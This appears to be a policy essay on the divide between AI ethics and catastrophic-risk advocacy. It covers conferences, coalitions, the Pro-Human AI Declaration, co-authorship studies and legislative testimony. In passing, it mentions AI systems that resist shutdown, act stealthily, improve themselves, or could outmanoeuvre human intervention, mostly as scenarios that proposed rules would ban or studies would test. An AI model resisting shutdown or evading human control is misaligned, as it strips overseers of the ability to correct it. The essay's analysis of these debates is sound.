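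The second conference, in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, published that July, contain 58 papers and seem better balanced than the first year's tracks. In a batch of 25 of them, judging by their titles, seven concern present harms: two are about privacy, two about bias or fairness, two about mental health, and one about AI companies' environmental claims. Three concern catastrophic risk: one on gaps in frontier safety policies, one on testing whether models can act stealthily, and one proposing an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Many of the others don't fit neatly into either category, such as a paper on complications in diabetic patients.

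Only one title in the batch, about unifying safety and ethics research, clearly covers both fields, so the proceedings mostly place the two agendas side by side. This is still useful, because fairness researchers used to have few chances to see work on superintelligence treaties.

Much of the association's known funding comes from the catastrophic-risk side. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $1.85 million, and a July 2026 notice with the same title lists another $1.95 million. Both grants are for general support, so the association can choose how to spend them. But if it relies heavily on them, it has a reason to avoid offending the funder.

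### The Partnership on AI and its company members

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practices for the industry. By 2024 it had 126 partner organizations in 16 countries. As of December 2025, someone from Apple chaired its board, and at least seven of the 17 directors worked for companies. Others came from the ACLU, the Ford Foundation, universities and think tanks.

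The Partnership on AI's programmes have covered fairness, work, the media and safety-critical uses of AI. In 2023 it published guidance on the responsible use of synthetic media, with early backing from OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC. It also published draft guidance that year on releasing large general-purpose models safely. It takes outside advice through committees. The Partnership's *European Steering Committee* describes one that includes Amazon and civil society groups and advises on its work in Europe, including how to implement the EU's code of practice.

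The Partnership's best example of integration is the AI Incident Database, which it announced in 2020 and which a separate nonprofit has owned since 2022. The database collects cases in which AI systems caused safety, fairness or other problems, so it serves people who study discrimination as well as people who study dangerous failures. Arnold and Toner thought both sides could support a public system for tracking incidents, among other measures.

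Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said that civil society had less and less of a role, and that the Partnership had neither changed the companies' attitudes nor led them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership's approach to assessing risks, and wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance. The Partnership would find it hard to recommend such a ban if some of its members want to sell the technology.

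The Partnership on AI has partly conceded the point about representation. Its *PAI Announces Policy Steering Committee* says policymaking needs more collaboration between sectors, "with a special focus on growing civil society and global representation". But the new committee is only advisory.

The argument for including companies is that they are the ones that must change their practices. Olga Nowicka, who works on EU policy at OpenAI and joined the European committee, said in the Partnership on AI's announcement that it was uniquely placed to bring industry and civil society together, though as an OpenAI employee she has an interest in saying so. The guidance on synthetic media is better evidence, because companies that make or distribute such media publicly backed it, and Access Now could not have achieved that by resigning. But the guidance is voluntary, and a company can ignore it once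 following it becomes expensive. Access Now's criticism therefore seems right on anything that companies strongly oppose.

### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration demands

In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought unions, churches, parents' groups and AI researchers together to write a joint declaration. No leading AI company signed it. Participants wrote the declaration during several workshops and finalized it after meeting in New Orleans to ratify it, according to the institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

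*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 clauses under five themes. At least nine concern harms that AI systems already do:

- Three are about children or dangerous chatbots. Companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment or stunt their development, and chatbots must pass tests for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts before release.
- Three are about deception and addiction. Companies must label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, AI must identify itself as artificial, and it must not cause compulsive use.
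- Two are about privacy, including a right to delete personal data from the sets used to train AI.
- One requires AI that does the work of a doctor, lawyer or therapist to meet the duties that bind those professions.

Four clauses deal directly with catastrophic risk. They would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They would require off-switches in powerful systems, and independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous AI that might be hard to control. They would also ban systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without human help, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction.

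The other clauses mostly concern monopolies, jobs, civil liberties and corporate responsibility, or state principles general enough to apply to almost any AI system. One such principle, that humans should be able to understand and override AI, is as relevant to bail software as to superintelligence.

None of the 33 clauses mentions bias or discrimination. This is a large omission for a text that covers so many present harms, since discrimination was central to AI ethics long before parents began to worry about chatbots. The declaration would help victims of discrimination only indirectly. Under one clause, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. Others would make developers and users of AI legally liable.

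The declaration's liability clauses also come closest to integrating the two agendas. The only clause that names a harm from each calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Elsewhere the agendas are mostly separate, with superintelligence under the first theme and children under the third.

Consensus made some of the text vaguer. A clause requiring AI to be "transparent, accountable, reliable" contains almost nothing a legislator could write into a bill. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note saying that some provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy. Hardin reports that the most popular principle in a poll was one that is hard to disagree with, that humanity must remain in control of AI, with 83% agreement.

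But a teachers' union and a conservative family institute both endorsed the superintelligence clause, which is quite specific and which most AI companies would dislike. Very different groups can agree on specific demands, at least when they don't make their money from the product they want to restrict.

### Who signed it, and who did not

By May 2026, more than 200 organizations had signed, up from just over 40 at the launch. The table lists some of the main signatories by type.

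| Type of organization | Examples |
|---|---|
| Labour unions and their institutes | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA |
| Faith and family groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association, Institute for Family Studies |
| Parents' and child-safety groups | Blessed Mother Family Foundation, Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI |
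| Consumer and democracy groups | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Protect Democracy |
| Economic justice groups | Economic Security Project, Tech Equity |
| Technology ethics and policy groups | Center for Humane Technology, Center for AI and Digital Policy |
| Dual-agenda groups | Encode |
| Small businesses and others | Travel Lemming, Ethical Sales, Arizona Green Party |

The total slightly overstates the declaration's support, because a few organizations appear twice, one entry reads "Self", and many others are small firms with no evident connection to AI policy. The unions and the larger advocacy groups matter more than the total, because they have members, lobbyists or both.

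The individual signatories are even more varied. They include Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, as well as Bengio and Russell. But an employee's signature does not commit the employer. Staff members of the Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed as individuals, while neither organization is on the list of organizational endorsers.

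Several prominent ethics and civil liberties organizations are not on that list, including the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society, the privacy group EPIC and the ACLU. Their absence does not show that they oppose the declaration. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now with Crawford and now runs the Signal Foundation, signed it as an individual.

Three of the absent organizations, Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute and EPIC, signed a separate joint statement that the AI Now Institute published. The Economic Security Project and Demand Progress Education Fund signed both that statement and the declaration. The campaign group Ekō also signed AI Now's statement, and it runs *Pro Human Declaration*, a petition seeking one million supporters for the declaration. So the two networks overlap, but more through economic justice and campaign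 groups than through the best-known AI ethics institutes.

Because those institutes are missing from the signatories, the declaration is weaker evidence that the two camps have reconciled than its range of supporters suggests. It brings catastrophic-risk groups together with unions, conservatives and parents, most of whom took no part in the 2023 dispute. This coalition may well be more useful in Congress than reconciling with academic critics would be.

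### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

Six months later, some of the same people set up a permanent organization. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it on 15 September. Its members come from technology, research, investment, philanthropy and political organizing. Tomicah Tillemann, its chief executive and a co-founder, had signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute. The other co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty.

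The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a steering committee drawn from five organizations: the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and the Quebec research institute Mila. Unions, churches and parents' groups gave the declaration much of its breadth, but none are represented on the committee. The coalition's other members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI Safety Asia, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative and the Atlantic Council.

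The coalition divides its work into five streams. Members will coordinate policy at state, federal and international level, design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", and encourage cooperation among countries other than the United States and China. They will also develop campaign messages and try to create market demand for better AI.

All five could serve either agenda, which makes integration possible. But sorting the work by method also lets members put off deciding which harms to prioritize. The coalition is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell from its plans which will happen.

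The Coalition also sounds more like a campaign than the Partnership on AI does. Its website reads, "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." If the Coalition means to lobby, its policy stream will be the hard part, because members will have to agree on particular bills rather than principles.

### The Center for AI and Digital Policy

The Center for AI and Digital Policy belongs to the coalition and signed the declaration, but it works more like a watchdog than a convening body. Marc Rotenberg founded it after leading EPIC for many years. The center trains people from many countries in AI policy and publishes an index that rates governments' AI policies against democratic values.

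In March 2023 the center asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing further commercial versions of GPT-4, arguing that the model was biased, deceptive and a risk to public safety. The complaint covered both discrimination and broader dangers, combining the two camps' concerns more closely than most of the declaration's clauses do. The center did not need the agreement of OpenAI or any other AI company to file it.

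## Researchers who work in both fields

Two recent studies measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are in their published work. One looked at co-authorship, and the other at how papers in each field treat the other field. Both found that little work spans the two fields, though some of their most striking numbers should be given less weight. A few researchers do work on both agendas, and some of them have taken that work to legislators.

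### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either field. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10% both.

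They then mapped the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people in the same camp, which was 83.1%. They also found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains.

An invented network of nine researchers shows how the measures work. Eight of them form four pairs of co-authors, two in safety and two in ethics. The ninth, Hana, works mostly on safety and has written with one member of each pair, which brings the total to eight links. Only her two links to ethics researchers cross between camps, so homophily is six out of eight, or 75%. There are 16 ways to match one of the other safety researchers with an ethics researcher, and in every case the chain of co-authors connecting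 them runs through Hana.

Hana is central because she writes with so many people, and she would be almost as central if the two camps didn't exist. Her position therefore doesn't show that she alone holds them together. We can test this by keeping every link but swapping the labels of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, neither of whom has written with Hana. Two of the pairs then contain one person from each camp, and homophily drops to 50%, but 14 of the 16 chains still run through Hana.

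Roytburg and Miller ran this test on the real network, shuffling the labels at random 1,000 times. With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of the chains. So only about five of the 58 percentage points are related to safety and ethics. The rest would be expected in any network where a few prolific people have many co-authors.

They also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the top 1%'s share fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, and the share fell to zero with shuffled labels too.

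Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field. However, they don't explain how they counted the links of authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the authors on the map. Every direct link between the two fields must involve one of these authors. Under the study's definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. The two can't be co-authors, because their joint paper would have to be both.

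The mixed group may also be too large. The safety keywords include general words such as "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validation could count as mixed.

The lengths of the chains are more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. However, only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to have a short chain to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Some of the apparent distance between the camps is probably due to ethics researchers being loosely connected to each other.

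### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main ethics conferences. The other 1,780 came from safety researchers and laboratories and included preprints, which Roytburg and Miller left out.

Each paper received two scores from one to four. Engagement measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both. Counting three or four as high gives four modes:

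- Radical confrontation (high engagement, low integration). The paper discusses the other field mainly in order to reject its views.
- Disengagement (low on both). The paper stays within its own field.
- Compartmentalized coexistence (low engagement, high integration). The paper puts both fields' concerns side by side but avoids the points on which they disagree.
- Critical bridging (high on both). The paper works on a shared problem and is open about the disagreements.

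Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging but also see uses for confrontation and coexistence. Confrontation can show whose evidence researchers in a field take seriously. Coexistence lets people form broad coalitions without settling deep disagreements, which is roughly what the signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration did.

They could classify all but 19 of the papers:

| Mode | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
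|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 (95.4%) | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Most of the 95.4% reflects ordinary specialization, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field, but they count every paper with two low scores as disengaged. That includes papers on topics such as how image classifiers handle noisy data, which have little reason to mention discrimination.

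The differences between the fields are clearer. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, while safety papers were more likely to coexist or bridge. This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from ethicists, though it rests on only 26 confrontational papers from ethics and six from safety. Safety papers bridged more often largely because they mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety. Among papers that mentioned the other field, bridging was about equally common, at 4.8% in ethics and 5.4% in safety.

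Research that engages with both fields is mostly about values. A typical bridging paper examines whose preferences should guide a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences. Confrontational papers dispute whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target. Technical work almost never connects the two fields. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

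Public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, appeared in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do. It appeared in seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. The numbers are small, but ethics researchers who write about enforcement often seem to do so while attacking the safety field, even though both sides have reasons to want audits.

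All these scores came from a language model, GPT-6 Luna. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever its scores differed from theirs and changed their own scores if they were convinced, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Because the later figures partly reflect how persuasive the explanations were, the earlier ones are a better guide to the model's reliability.

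They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had put in the disengaged group. If the model misclassified even 1% of that group, it missed about 34 papers, more than half the total of 59 bridging papers. The total is best treated as evidence that there are very few bridging papers, not as an exact count.

### Bengio and Russell at the Senate

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who work on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology on 25 July 2023, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

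Bengio worked on present harms before he became known for warning about loss of control. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he says he had put considerable effort into raising awareness of race and gender discrimination, AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power, and had contributed to the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. Systems such as ChatGPT then surprised him. He had thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but he revised his estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades. Revanur changed her mind for much the same reason.

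In his testimony, he described three ways AI might cause major harm. People might use it as a weapon. It might cause harm that nobody intended, as when a loan algorithm trained on biased data turns down people of colour. Or people might lose control of it.

Bengio connected these harms through misalignment. He counted a vision system that recognizes Black faces poorly as an existing case, and argued that the problem becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. Roytburg and Miller note that many ethics researchers tend to trace such failures to social institutions and historical inequality rather than to a badly specified goal.

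Before he testified in 2023, Stuart Russell had spent a decade studying how people can keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. He had also co-written research suggesting that social media recommendation systems learn to change users' preferences so that the users become easier to predict. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) lists bias, manipulation, deepfakes and lost jobs as risks of current systems, and human extinction as a possible result of more general ones.

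In his testimony, Russell proposed one remedy for both kinds of harm. Regulators would set basic safety requirements and remove any system that violated them from the market. He wrote that neither systems that give guidance on biological weapons nor systems that defame real people "can be allowed to remain in the market". Lawmakers could adopt such a rule without deciding which harm matters more.

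Catastrophic-risk groups welcomed the Senate hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the witnesses for discussing existential risk and collected quotations about it. It also noted that the hearing covered privacy, misinformation and jobs. In *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, Aguirre (2023) applauded the committee for consulting experts and mentioned both discrimination and existential threats. An opinion piece in The Hill called the choice between ethics and risk a false one and said that experts such as Bengio and Russell increasingly recommended addressing both.

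Ethics organizations were less happy with the Senate's work, though they did not criticize these two witnesses. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute warned that "fear-mongering about future AI harms" could distract from what lawmakers could do immediately. In December 2023 Bengio took part in a Senate forum on AI risks (Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*). In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), prepared for a forum on "doomsday scenarios" that month, the director of Data & Society urged senators to put present harms first.

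Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, objects that participants in the subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The July panel was better, since two of its three witnesses were university professors, but none of the three worked mainly on discrimination.

Bengio later supported specific legislation. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced SB 1047, the frontier model bill, in a release titled *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Bengio called the bill "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators". His support for the bill is clearer evidence than his signature on *AI 2030*, because a named bill can pass or fail.

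### Raji and the value of knowing how to audit

Deborah Raji's background is in AI ethics. In 2019 she and Joy Buolamwini studied what happens when auditors publicly name companies whose AI products give biased results. She has held fellowships at the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and has written papers with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, three of the four people who objected to the pause letter.

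Since 2023, institutions focused on catastrophic risk have also sought out Raji. According to her CV, she was a delegate to Britain's AI Safety Summit, spoke at a conference on companies' frontier safety frameworks and joined an advisory group for Canada's AI safety institute. This is probably largely because of her expertise in auditing, since someone who knows how to check a company's claims about bias can help work out how to check its claims about dangerous capabilities.

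Raji takes part in these institutions but may not share their main worry. The research themes on her CV are auditing, evaluation, research ethics and whether AI systems work once people use them. As an example of radical confrontation, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the argument that fears of losing control assume a competence that many deployed systems lack. They appear to be citing a 2022 paper by Raji. If so, she has both confronted the safety field in print and helped with its practical work. The four modes don't cover this combination because they classify papers rather than people.

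In September 2023, Raji attended the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted her as one of three attendees who were AI researchers, ethicists or advocates. She had already complained publicly of "a severe underrepresentation of civil society, academia and advocacy groups" in such settings. She also joined a civil rights roundtable organized by Senator Cory Booker that year and Representative Ro Khanna's academic roundtable in 2024.

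Raji's most relevant work for state law was on an expert report that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists her in the writing and editing group and Bengio among the reviewers of the draft. The report took no position on any bill, but it recommended whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harms after a model's release.

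They also took a position on what counts as evidence, one of the deepest disagreements between the two fields. They wrote that policymakers should consider both harms that have already happened and predictions based on modelling, simulation and tests in which experts try to make a system fail. A bias researcher and a bioweapons researcher could both work with that standard. It is hard to know how much of this came from Raji, because members of the group did different jobs, from drafting to analysing feedback.

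Raji seems to have kept her standing among ethics researchers. She was on the steering committee of FAccT, the fairness conference, until 2025, and has advised the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' technology center since 2023. But audits, her specialty, have critics among ethics researchers. Myers West, though not talking about Raji, was disappointed by the emphasis on audits in Schumer's effort, because audits leave poorly funded outsiders to police some of the world's richest companies.

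### Kasirzadeh's work on a shared theory

Atoosa Kasirzadeh has worked on the relationship between the fields mostly through research. Kasirzadeh holds posts in philosophy and computing at Carnegie Mellon University and is affiliated with Google DeepMind. In 2024 Kasirzadeh, Bengio and many others published a long list of unsolved problems in making language models safe. They warned, for example, that making each AI agent safe on its own is not enough when many interact.

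A 2025 paper by Kasirzadeh puts today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on one continuum. In both cases, power becomes more unequal and people lose some of their ability to direct their own lives. This idea gives advocates a reason other than tactics to treat the two agendas together. It is little help in deciding which bill to write, since limiting a landlord's screening software still takes different rules from limiting the training of a frontier model.

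Bo and colleagues count Kasirzadeh among the scholars trying to close the gap between the two fields. There is no sign that Kasirzadeh has testified on a bill or sat on a legislative panel, so any effect on law has been indirect.

### What co-authorship cannot show about advocacy

Most of these four people's policy work does not appear in co-authorship data. Bengio, Russell and Raji all co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, but Roytburg and Miller's network excludes it because it is not a conference paper. The network also excludes the California report, a Senate hearing and a letter to Congress. Encode's founder, Revanur, would appear in it only if she had published at least two relevant papers at those 12 conferences.

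Co-authorship is also weak evidence of political agreement. Two people can write about the same flaw in a model and disagree about whether the state should punish its developer. Organizations can also sponsor a bill together even if none of their staff has written a research paper.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. They found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others, and that many participants reported tensions with their mentors, institutions or sectors. Such pressure could also discourage a young researcher from publicly backing a bill from the other camp. But the survey was about research with human participants, not about politics, and most recruitment was through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, so people who avoid the other camp altogether were probably less likely to be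 asked.

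## The arguments for treating both agendas as one cause

Since so few researchers work across the two fields, campaign groups that combine the agendas have had to find reasons of their own. Four are common:

- Both kinds of harm come from powerful companies that answer to nobody outside them.
- The same rules would curb both.
- Both get worse as society hands more decisions to machines.
- Allies with different goals can still resist a common opponent.

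Dual-agenda groups tend to state these arguments in a sentence or a slogan, and researchers and essayists have supplied most of the detail. The arguments are fairly independent, so someone who thinks AI will never escape human control can still accept the one that both agendas face a common opponent.

### Companies that answer to nobody

A few companies decide which advanced AI systems to build and when to release them. One argument is that these systems do harm, from a child's suicide to an engineered pandemic, because nobody outside the companies can check or overrule those decisions. If so, a group that makes the companies answer to outsiders would reduce both kinds of harm. The Pro-Human AI Coalition hints at this argument when it asks for AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", since "democratized" is a demand about who holds power.

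The premise about who decides is largely true of frontier models, which very few organizations can afford to train. The premise about causes is harder to defend. A county court chooses its own bail software, and a landlord may buy a screening tool from a vendor with 20 employees. Loss of control also has a cause largely unrelated to corporate power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) begins its summary of that danger with the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want a machine to do. A publicly owned laboratory with excellent oversight would have the same difficulty.

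Supporters can reply that people still choose to build and release each system, and that the law can regulate that choice. A legislature can't solve the alignment problem, but it can forbid a release until the developer shows that the system is safe. That is a good answer in the case of frontier developers, though it does little for the landlord's tenants. The argument is strongest when one company might cause both kinds of harm, for example if its chatbot befriends lonely teenagers and its next model could help somebody make a pathogen. This may be one reason Encode's work on present harms has moved from bail algorithms to chatbots.

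AlgorithmWatch accepts the point about accountability but draws a different conclusion. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), is subtitled "not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as versatile as a person.) If unaccountable companies are the root problem, a group can work on that without mentioning extinction, so a dual-agenda group needs a further reason to campaign on catastrophe. The best reason is probably that some measures, such as limits on training the most powerful models, are hard to justify unless catastrophe is a real possibility.

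### Rules that would curb both harms

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute relied on this argument in their 2023 letter on licensing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make it more generally in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for campaign and policy organizations, including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and want the public to demand action on AI. They write that "the same regulatory scaffolding designed to prevent narrow harms" can also support measures against systemic threats. Their example is suicide after conversations with chatbots. If lawmakers respond by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, the institutions they create can later deal with catastrophic risks.

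Arnold and Toner explain what some of these institutions would need. Government would have to pay AI experts better and hire them faster. It would also have to fund the science of measuring AI systems, because most risk assessments depend on people improvising ways to make a system misbehave, and others can't reproduce their results. The government could create a market for audits by requiring outside certification for some of the AI that federal agencies buy. A public board could then supervise the auditors, as one already does for firms that audit public companies.

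The main objection is that the rules overlap more in name than in content. The table compares what each agenda would need from them.

| Rule | To reduce discrimination | To prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Compare results for different groups of people, in the setting where an organization uses the system | Have experts test before release whether the model gives dangerous help or evades control |
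| Disclosure | Publish training data and error rates by group | Report safety plans and test results, while keeping some dangerous details secret |
| Liability | Compensate people after the harm and deter the next case | Deter beforehand, since no developer could pay for a pandemic |
| Scope | Cover any system that affects people's rights, however small | Cover the few models trained with the most computing power |

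The two agendas differ most seriously in scope. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest models and overlooked risks from smaller, specialized ones. They also concede that the two agendas can favour different technical work. Removing biased and toxic text from training data makes sense as a way to reduce present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to reduce that risk.

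Supporters of a joint agenda reply that much of the regulatory capacity built for one agenda can serve the other, even if the tests cannot. An agency that can demand documents from a developer and has staff who understand them is useful for either purpose. This seems right, but it supports only bills that build such capacity. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at "shallow interventions, such as age restrictions on chatbots". One way to judge a bill is to set aside the harm it names and see what remains useful to the other agenda. An audit office would still be of some use, while an age limit would be of almost none.

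### Handing decisions to machines

People who make this argument see a biased bail score and a future loss of control as early and late stages of one process. Institutions give AI systems more authority, check the results less often, and find it harder to take the authority back. Revanur's fears before and after she changed her mind both fit this pattern. Encode's most direct application of the idea is the defence law provision that keeps the final decision to use nuclear weapons with humans.

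*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems may "magnify, complicate, or exacerbate other existential risks". For instance, a public that has stopped trusting video evidence because of deepfakes might respond worse to a pandemic. The argument applies even if no AI system ever escapes control.

One objection is that some catastrophes would not happen gradually. A terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen doesn't need any institution to delegate anything. Swoboda and colleagues also describe an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself again and soon far surpasses people. In that case, years of experience with biased lending software would give little warning.

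A possible answer is that people would first have to make several bad choices. They would have to build such a system, give it resources and perhaps connect it to weapons, and they could stop at any point. Swoboda and colleagues accept this for choices made before a superintelligence exists. They doubt that later chances to intervene would be worth much, because a system that plans and persuades better than people could probably get around any intervention. If they are right, people should limit what machines decide well before anyone thinks the machines are dangerous.

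The argument also risks proving too much, because if both harms belong to one process, working on its early stages may be enough. An essay in the magazine Noema takes roughly this position. Its examples include AI in a nuclear strike system, and it says that such disasters are "more likely to occur with flawed, not-so-intelligent AI systems". On this view, working on surveillance, disinformation and military misuse would also reduce the long-term danger.

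Swoboda and colleagues examine the related argument that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and malice, so reducing those failings would be enough. They reply that humanity may get only one chance to handle a superintelligent system correctly, and that separate research teams might each act carefully and still produce something dangerous together. They add that somebody has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. This is a strong reply about loss of control, but the Noema essay may well be right about accidents with flawed systems, where groups on either agenda could do the same work.

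### A common opponent

The tactical argument for working together is that AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates both want binding rules and much of the industry does not, so the industry gains when the two camps fight each other. The Pro-Human AI Coalition expresses this argument in its slogan, which sets humanity against the lobbyists of "Big AI".

Arnold and Toner gave some evidence for this in 2024. One technology executive had argued against regulating AI until "some meaningful harm" was happening. A venture capitalist's manifesto listed existential risk and tech ethics together under the heading "The Enemy". Most of the dozens of AI bills in Congress had stalled. Arnold and Toner blamed this partly on the feud, though they said regulating over industry objections would have been hard anyway. Most bills in Congress fail, so it is difficult to know how much the feud mattered.

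Some people on the ethics side deny that those who warn of existential risk are allies. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, report that Emily Bender called them "not natural allies" and described them as powerful latecomers who ignored critics' long-standing work and used distraction tactics. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres linked their worldview to an ideology grounded in eugenics. Anyone who believes this has good reason to stay out of a coalition, especially since the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement.

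However, an alliance can be narrow, and its members need not endorse each other's philosophies. Sætra and Danaher think the two sides might manage a "politically convenient détente" on a few matters, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI, though they say the chance may be slim. Bender's complaint also applies much more to AI laboratory executives than to the American Federation of Teachers, which signed the declaration's demand to prohibit superintelligence. Federal preemption has since given very different groups a specific measure to oppose together.

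An alliance based only on a shared opponent breaks easily. The opponent can offer one side what it wants, such as a child-safety law, in return for dropping the rules on frontier models. An organization that works on both agendas has more reason to refuse such a deal than a coalition of single-issue groups.

### Where the agendas conflict

The clearest conflict is over how many organizations should be able to build the most advanced AI. A small number has advantages for people worried about catastrophe, because inspectors have fewer sites to visit, developers have fewer rivals to race against, and thieves have fewer copies of a dangerous model to steal. People worried about concentrated power, however, see having so few developers as a harm in itself. Joanna Bryson, a critic whom Sætra and Danaher quote, suspected that the people behind the 2023 warnings wanted to "build regulatory institutions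 to consolidate" the existing order.

Licensing could have this effect even if everybody means well. Suppose complying with a licence costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend only 0.1% of it, while a university laboratory would probably have to stop its work. Encode Justice asked for licensing in 2023, and *AI 2030* called for a global authority to limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. Both proposals could protect the largest companies from competition unless lawmakers added safeguards.

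Lawmakers could enforce competition law against the licensed companies, or pay for a public computing cluster as SB 1047 proposed. These measures help, but a cluster powerful enough to rival the leading laboratories would be one more place where somebody could build a dangerous model. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for prohibiting superintelligence for everyone until certain conditions are met, which avoids choosing who may build it. This position is consistent, but a prohibition is much harder to achieve than a licensing system.

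Enforcement creates another conflict. To limit the training of large models, a government has to know who has the computing hardware. To catch someone trying to make a weapon, a company may have to monitor what its users ask. Many people came to AI ethics because they opposed surveillance. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% will accept a lot more monitoring than someone who puts it at one in a million. The conflict is manageable while the proposed measures are mild, such as publishing a safety plan, but it would get much worse if a government started to treat extinction as likely.

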